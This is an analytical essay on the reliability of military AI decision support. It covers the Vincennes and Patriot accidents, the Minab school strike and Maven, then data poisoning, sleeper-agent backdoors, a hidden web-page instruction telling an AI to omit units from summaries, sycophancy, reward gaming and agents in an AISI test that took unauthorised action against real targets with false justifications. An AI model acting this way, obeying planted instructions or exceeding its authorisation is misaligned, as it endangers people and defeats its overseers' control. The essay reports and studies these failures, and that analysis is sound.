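On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system, which classified aircraft and matched weapons to targets, detected an aircraft and correctly showed that it was climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles, destroying the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 and killing everyone on board.

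The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had supplied accurate data and that human error, including the effects of stress, was the main cause. They and members of Congress pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously misread information that doesn't fit. Later researchers put more weight on awkward displays and too much information. Ding describes two ways the design could have misled the crew.

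The first concerns altitude. Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, a sailor had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad, during a battle. Some of the crew may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

The other possible cause is a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first tracked the airliner as 4474. A nearby American ship, the USS *Sides*, was tracking it as 4131, and Aegis seems to have merged the two records under 4131 without alerting anyone. It then reused 4474 for an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked for an update on 4474 would have received accurate data on that aircraft instead of the airliner. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed this sequence,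 which remains one of several explanations.

Nothing in either process would have prompted the crew to check again, and they had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired back.

Analysts could probably have found the altitude problem, because one engineer did. Matt Jaffe had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis during the Vietnam War and worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, which built Aegis. He pressed for a display of the rate of change in altitude and recalls screaming at his boss about it. He also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. He was recalling these events long afterwards, and the shootdown may have sharpened his memory of them.

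A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, does not have that weakness, because its staff did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown. They found that the Navy tested Aegis in unrealistic conditions. Simulated attacks came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was about to start when other aircraft left the range. The auditors did not identify the altitude display as a hazard, but a test with civilian traffic and unexpected attacks would have given crews a fair chance to discover it.

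### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system repeatedly treated friendly aircraft as threats. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. No one was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These incidents were three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

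In the Tornado case the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe worked poorly, and the operators had little other information with which to overrule the machine. They were also inexperienced and used to accepting its output. (Experiments on automation bias help explain why people do this.)

The military already knew about much of the problem. The identification equipment had performed badly in training exercises, and pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. Operational tests had shown that the software could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Army did not correct the fault or mention it in operators' training. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed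 the identification problem.

In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, the pulses from several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. This problem would have been much harder to find with one battery on a test range. To reproduce it, testers would have had to place several batteries as close together as the Army did in the war.

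### Why known faults survive

Ding traces such failures to the way the Pentagon buys software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and users try it near the end. By then, changes to the basic design are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions occur while developers are still working out the concept.

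Designers who rarely meet users can cause accidents in three ways. They build confusing displays, they fail to learn how people will use the equipment in the field, and by the time users find a fault, it is too late to correct it cheaply. An engineering psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel found that an insect could land on it and change the settings, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

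The second problem contributed to 28 deaths in 1991. A Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because its tracking became less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted soldiers would leave the computer on for so long without restarting it.

In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's crew had trouble understanding its touch-screen steering system, which Navy specialists in human factors had not helped to design. The Navy later surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

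Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, a software unit inside the US Air Force, had developed a flight-scheduling tool in short cycles, with users trying each version. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team rehearsed repairs on a separate copy and made them within 12 hours. The military directed 2,627 flights and evacuated more than 120,000 people.

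The argument is persuasive about how a known fault survives, but it is weaker evidence of how much safety the Pentagon would gain by changing its method. The waterfall method was so common that it presumably also produced many systems with good safety records, and Ding does not compare accident rates. He acknowledges that Kabul was a single 17-day operation, and that a scheduling error there would have had different consequences from firing at an airliner. He also doubts that developers should release software continuously, without fixed requirements, for something as dangerous as nuclear command and control.

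For AI, this implies that commanders, analysts and military lawyers should try a system while its designers can still change it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that generative models keep changing after a military adopts them, so a single test before purchase soon goes out of date.

### Maven in the war against Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say this was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89% from one month to the next.

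Accounts differ on what the software contributed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not create targets directly. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports.

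Part of the disagreement may be about words. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Software that ranks an existing list "prioritises" targets without discovering them. The figure of 1,000 therefore cannot show how many sites AI proposed that humans would not otherwise have targeted.

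A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each target may have received more attention than that, because many teams can work at once and can review fixed sites before a war starts. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has not released the number of people who did this work in February or the time they spent on each target. Those figures would be more informative than the number of targets.

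### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but had been fenced off from it for more than a decade. AP concluded that at least one American missile hit the school.

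In September, experts appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council judged that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump had said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

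The explanation for the strike comes mainly from unnamed officials. They told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, a preliminary finding that Futurism relayed. An official told Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this was not widely enough known across the agencies involved, and the people who prepared the target did not know it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and adds that the relevant computer systems did not share data.

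These accounts agree, which makes outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. But they may rely on some of the same officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

The evidence that over-reliance on AI contributed to the mistake is much weaker. O'Connor mentions press reports that blame it along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. According to The New York Times, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake, but officials told the paper that the strike was human error in any case. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered intelligence and maintained the target lists. The Pentagon has not disclosed what, if anything, Maven displayed about the school, which is basic information for judging whether decision support failed.

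The companies have said little that would settle it. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. CBS News reported that Anthropic's terms of use require humans to make decisions about targets. If Maven presented an old record as current, the school would have been on the list even if Palantir's code worked as designed and a human made the final decision.

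In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part in the strike on the school in Iran, citing the pending investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

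Analysis before the war could have found the weakness the officials describe. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the no-strike list, which records schools, hospitals and other protected sites, was out of date. The office was working on an update until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Asking how old each record was and who would see an analyst's correction would have exposed the danger.

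Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software would probably have caught the error, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings. This is plausible, but someone would have had to ask the software to compare old and new images of the building, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, also give reason for caution, since Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are two years old, though, and measure a different task. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them.

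### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Two older theories differ on whether careful organisations can prevent such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody expects. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Tightly coupled systems need central control so that everyone responds at once, but complex systems need local staff who can use their own judgement. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both, so systems of this kind would have accidents however hard people tried to prevent them.

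High-reliability organisation theory holds that good organisation can keep hazardous technology safe. It came from researchers who noticed that some dangerous operations rarely go wrong. They studied American aircraft carriers, among other operations, and found that crews trained constantly, reported mistakes and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge, even a junior sailor.

Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. Nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for high reliability theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. He found many more close calls than he had expected and concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. Extra safeguards sometimes increased the danger by adding complexity. Organisations also learned poorly from their failures, because officials sometimes hid or reinterpreted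 them to protect careers and budgets. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that no accidental nuclear war happened, but Sagan thought this was partly due to luck.

Perrow's theory fits some of the evidence well. The reused track number on the *Vincennes* and the false missile track over Iraq both arose from interactions between parts that worked roughly as designed, and in each case the crew had too little time to work out what was happening. The theory fits the 1980 alarms less well, because a standard error check would have caught the corrupted messages. It does not fit the reported account of Minab at all, because a target list compiled over years is loosely coupled and there was ample time to correct it.

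High-reliability theory explains Minab better, as a failure to pass on what an expert knew. Petrov also fits the theory, as an experienced officer who used his own judgement. But giving operators more discretion, as the theory advises, does not always help. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over firing, but this would have helped little when a crew had one minute and bad identification data. The captain of the *John S. McCain* used his discretion to run the steering system regularly in backup mode, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions. This removed safeguards that might have prevented the collision.

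Ding objects that both theories focus on the armed forces after they receive the equipment and so overlook the contractors and officials who shaped it. The cases mostly support him on that point. Better training could have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but it would not have fixed the lack of a rate-of-change indicator on their screen.

The cases support a limited version of normal accident theory. No analysis will catch every interaction, and a government should plan for the ones it misses. But in most of these cases, someone had already noticed an important weakness: Jaffe at RCA, the testers of Patriot, the specialists who had a correction ready in 1991, the analyst who recognised a school. Finding the hazard was easier than getting a person with authority to act on it. A list of failure modes would not have changed that, so a hazard analysis also has to name, for each one, someone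 who must either fix the problem or sign a statement accepting the risk.

### What the known cases leave out

That conclusion depends on a biased sample. Investigators who look back from a disaster can nearly always find an ignored warning, because large organisations produce so many. For every engineer who was right about a display, there may have been 50 who objected to features that never hurt anyone, and a program manager in 1975 could not tell which complaint would matter in 1988.

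The causes investigators find also depend on where they look. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding notes that military operators usually staff such boards and tend to avoid examining the decisions of senior procurement officials. His study covers only American cases, because he could interview the people involved and use the archives. Similar failures in the Chinese or Russian armed forces may have remained secret, as the 1983 alarm did for years.

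Routine successes are even less visible. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 warnings in 18 months that were serious enough for NORAD's officers to consider whether an attack was under way. The officers correctly dismissed all of them, and almost nobody has heard of them. Similarly, the count of 12 Patriot encounters, three of them mistaken, excludes every friendly aircraft that the batteries correctly left alone, which makes the error rate look worse than it was.

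The selection of cases also affects which error seems more dangerous. The 28 soldiers killed in 1991 and the 37 sailors killed on the *Stark* died because their defences did not respond to real attacks, but a reader who knows only about NORAD, Petrov and the *Vincennes* might conclude that people should distrust warnings of attack. Historians can study only the nuclear false alarms that people caught in time, since one that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. The record therefore makes the safeguards look more dependable than they were.

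Armed forces can reduce some of this bias by checking a random sample of outputs, including those nobody complained about, and by recording near misses before anyone knows whether they will matter. Lewis recommends something similar for targeting. He told O'Connor that militaries cannot know whether their tools are making matters better or worse unless they assess the effects of operations that use AI.

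## Errors in the data and in the model

A decision support system can produce wrong output because its data are false or because its model produces a false result from accurate data. Engineers could trace many errors in older systems to a particular rule or circuit. A model that learns from data has no list of rules to inspect, so engineers mostly discover its errors by watching what it does.

### Old, missing and one-sided records

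Some errors come from records that were once correct but are now out of date. A model that ranks targets may treat a ten-year-old entry like one from yesterday unless its designers supply the date and train it to give less weight to old entries. A missing entry is harder to allow for because it has no date to check.

This failure has already occurred in operations, if officials' accounts of the strike on the school in Minab are right. A more capable model does not make an outdated record accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the idea of automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag discrepancies for a person to check.

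Data can also mislead when every record is accurate. Suppose 50 military vehicles pass through each of two valleys every month, but drones watch the first valley 80% of the time and the second only 20%. The records will show about 40 vehicles in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on them will rate the first valley four times as active, and a commander who trusts it may send even more drones there. Checking each record for accuracy would not reveal the bias.

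Military data have gaps of this kind. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, explained that armed forces may have many overhead images of an object but very few from other angles, because nobody needed those at the time.

### Poisoned training data and spoofed inputs

An enemy can cause errors deliberately. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data. Spoofing gives the model false inputs while it is in use, without changing the model itself.

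Suppose developers train a vehicle detector partly on images from the internet. An enemy plants pictures of missile launchers that carry a small painted mark and labels them as civilian lorries, so the model learns to associate the mark with lorries. If none of the developers' test images contain the mark, the model scores as well as before. When war begins, the enemy paints the mark on its real launchers so that the model will classify them as lorries. ARI, an American advocacy group, warns that operators would have no way to notice this at the time, because the software would be doing what the corrupted data had trained it to do.

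Someone with access to a language model can tamper with it in a similar way, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call such models sleeper agents and cite research suggesting that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it. Their evidence for poisoning, spoofing and sleeper agents comes from experiments rather than military operations, although a government that discovered a poisoned model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

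Spoofing can be very cheap. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image recognition system confidently classify it as a speed limit sign. ARI concludes that humans should stay involved because they can recognise such tricks, but to do so they need to see the sign itself. An analyst who sees only the label "speed limit" has no better chance than the machine. People also fall for decoys, and ordinary concealment still works against software. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

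Language models can also mistake text in a document for an instruction. An enemy could hide in a web page an instruction for any AI that reads the page to leave certain units out of its summary.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A model can also fail without any tampering. One trained to find armoured vehicles in desert images may rely on dark shapes against pale ground, a pattern that disappears in a forest or under snow. Tests on more desert images would not expose the problem.

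Distribution shift of this kind has occurred in operations. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was not useful when American staff used it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Developers had to add new satellite images of the Ukrainian landscape to the training data.

ARI argues that neither operators nor the software can be relied on to detect such errors as they happen. In its own example, people did notice, and developers improved the model, but that failure was complete and therefore easy to spot. If accuracy had only dropped from 85% to 70%, staff might have kept using the tool for months.

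Retraining can correct for a shift in conditions only after people have found it. Newer models are trained on more varied data, which should leave fewer unfamiliar conditions, but an enemy can look for the ones that remain. Armies also have a harder time collecting data in advance than makers of driverless cars do. A carmaker can send its cars out in the rain, but an army cannot photograph a rival's wartime camouflage before the rival uses it.

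### Invented facts and inconsistent answers

Language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, so they can produce a plausible date, quotation or unit number that has no source. Researchers call this hallucination. Someone reading an intelligence summary can't tell an invented regiment from a real one from the text alone.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 5 questions wrongly and declines to answer 15, its rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

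The best results have improved quickly. The lowest rate reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) was 28% in November 2025, and by April 2026 the company listed a rate of 17%. In the current version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest is 4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, older results no longer describe the best models. Kane and Chaudhry, for example, quote rates of 27 to 85% on short factual questions from a 2025 benchmark.

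Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but it is not the model that makes up answers least often. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it did not get right.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate (8%), presumably because it often declines to answer. A buyer who looked only at this rate could end up with a tool that makes few errors but is seldom useful. More generally, Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim wrote in a 2023 CSET brief that techniques that make AI more robust against one problem tend to reduce its performance elsewhere.

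Models can also give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

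These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The type of error matters more for military use, because much of the data a targeting system processes is pictures, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

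Small error rates also add up over time. If the warning tool from the earlier example gave a sound assessment on 97% of mornings, and its errors were independent, the chance of a 30-day month without a mistake would be only about 40%.

TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI also made things up in military targeting tests. In DASH-2, a 2025 exercise in planning air strikes, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Human plans also fail, so the useful comparison would be how many workable plans the AI and the staff each had after checking, with the checking time included.

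Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he favours narrow uses of AI because operators still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*).

### When "90% sure" is wrong

Many systems attach a confidence level to each output. A model is well calibrated if these levels match how often it is right. If it marks 100 identifications "90% sure", about 90 should be correct, so a commander who approves all 100 can expect about ten mistakes.

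Now suppose only 70 of the 100 identifications are correct. The list contains 30 mistakes, three times as many as the commander accepted, and does not show which they are. A reviewer who expects ten errors may stop after finding ten and leave 20 on the list. If the commander's rule is to consider only identifications rated at least 90% likely to be correct, an accurate rating of 70% would have kept all 100 off the list.

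Testers need to check calibration separately for each kind of condition, because one correction may not fit them all. For example, 60 of the identifications might have come from familiar terrain, where 54 were right, and 40 from unfamiliar terrain, where 16 were right. Reading every "90%" as "70%" would then be too low for familiar terrain, where 90% were right, and far too high for unfamiliar terrain, where 40% were right.

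A model's confidence can also become misleading when its targets are rarer in the field than in testing, even if its error rates stay the same. Imagine a detector that finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 10% of empty sites. Developers test it on 100 sites with launchers and 100 without. It raises 100 alerts, of which 90 are right, so they label each alert "90% sure". In the field, only 10 of 1,000 sites contain a launcher. The detector finds 9 of them and also flags 99 empty sites, so only 9 of its 108 alerts, about 8%, are right.

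*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target recognition program that was right about 25% of the time while indicating 90% confidence. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the program had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle, and testers then had it look for several from almost directly above. The change in viewpoint made the program much less accurate without making it correspondingly less confident, which shows how distribution shift can ruin calibration. The trial took place in 2021, so the figures don't indicate current accuracy.

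### Agreement and shortcuts

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training can reward agreement over accuracy. The result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down likely civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

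Researchers can test whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure by asking it a factual question and, if it answers correctly, pressing it to change its answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes four kinds of pressure: contradicting the answer, expressing certainty, citing an authority and insisting repeatedly. It also includes neutral interruptions, such as a request to reply with one word, which help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of a longer conversation.

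A good model should change its answer when a user gives it new evidence, but not when the user merely repeats a claim. If an officer says that a building is empty because a patrol searched it an hour ago, for example, the model should lower its estimate of civilian harm. The evidence of sycophancy comes from experiments and ordinary chatbots, but sycophancy would be hard to detect in a headquarters because the person best placed to notice it is the one the model agrees with.

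Training can also reward what is easy to measure instead of what the commander wants. Suppose developers reward a system for each target that analysts later confirm, and analysts can confirm a parked lorry 95% of the time but a mobile command post only 40% of the time. The system will learn to rank the lorry first, even if the command post is worth ten lorries to the commander. A reward weighted by military value would rank the command post first, with a score of 4 (0.4 × 10) against 0.95 for the lorry.

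Rosen and Anderson-Samways also count this among the failures seen in experiments. A more capable model does not necessarily avoid it, since it may be better at earning whatever the developers reward. A reward based only on tactical gain could favour options that escalate a conflict.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and can use tools, for example to search databases or send messages. If it takes a shortcut, it can take a wrong action as well as make a bad recommendation. An agent told to confirm a target might redirect a drone over a border without authorisation to get a better picture.

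In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge. In a small minority of runs, agents went beyond the test and took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. An error in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to complete as intended in some runs, but agents exceeded their limits in runs without that error too.

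Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model responsible for most of the incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were not real. It frequently went ahead even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This weakens one safeguard that Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend, keeping a readable record of the model's reasoning, because the record may contain a reassuring but false justification. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave in real use.

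Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had reached the internet. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all in misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and none of similar severity elsewhere. But in most of the transcripts searched, the model had little opportunity to do damage, so the rate could be higher for agents with military permissions.

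### Teams of agents

Developers can divide a large task among several agents. One might read satellite images, another intercepted messages and a third the no-strike list, while a fourth combines their work. If each agent checks only its own part, they may all miss an error that becomes visible when the parts are combined.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The agents worked either alone or in a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

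With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. More capable models therefore do not reliably make safer teams, and a good result on one task is a poor predictor of results on others.

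In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it would miss patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in that task, but less of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with authority to change any other agent's work. In a targeting system, this agent could check the final list against the no-strike list and remove entries.

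A program that treated every patient would have caught every case, so the study measured how much weight agents gave to safety rather than how well they programmed. The study covered only Claude models, and every agent in a team used the same model, so a safety lead would share the other agents' blind spots.

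## Why human review misses errors

Governments commonly guard against faulty AI output by requiring a person to approve it. Reviewers may accept errors too readily, or see only the evidence that fits what they expect. They can lose the skill to notice mistakes, and they never see the options that the software has already discarded. They also sometimes reject correct output.

### How reliance varies with experience of AI

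In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's identifying features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

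People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they identified an average of only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly when practicing, barely better than tossing a coin.

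### Cadets and officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right.

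Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That probably overstates the aversion, because the figures seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. The researchers counted anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials is about what would be expected if they included every easier round with AI advice.

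The experiment does not establish that West Point's training made the cadets resist bad advice, because the researchers did not assign anyone to training at random. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, before chatbots were common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. With a warning system, these errors may be worse than following bad advice.

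Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little to compare them with. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 for AI that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous AI. This contradicts the idea that officers defer uncritically to machines, but the survey measured trust and did not test whether officers could catch a mistake.

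### What doctors do with wrong advice

Most of the experiments with language models have used doctors, who, like intelligence analysts, must reach a judgement from incomplete evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

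In another trial, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower in diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did not involve a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,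 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and let wrong AI advice overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial checked for general changes in the notes and did not test whether doctors would catch a serious error.

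Part of the disagreement is arithmetic, since 7% of all assessments could be a large share of the cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was right. The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the advice. A cadet could compare a wing with a picture in a guide, whereas classifying a mammogram requires judgement. If this explanation is right, reviewers should be better at spotting a lorry mislabelled as a launcher than at spotting a poor estimate of a rival's intentions.

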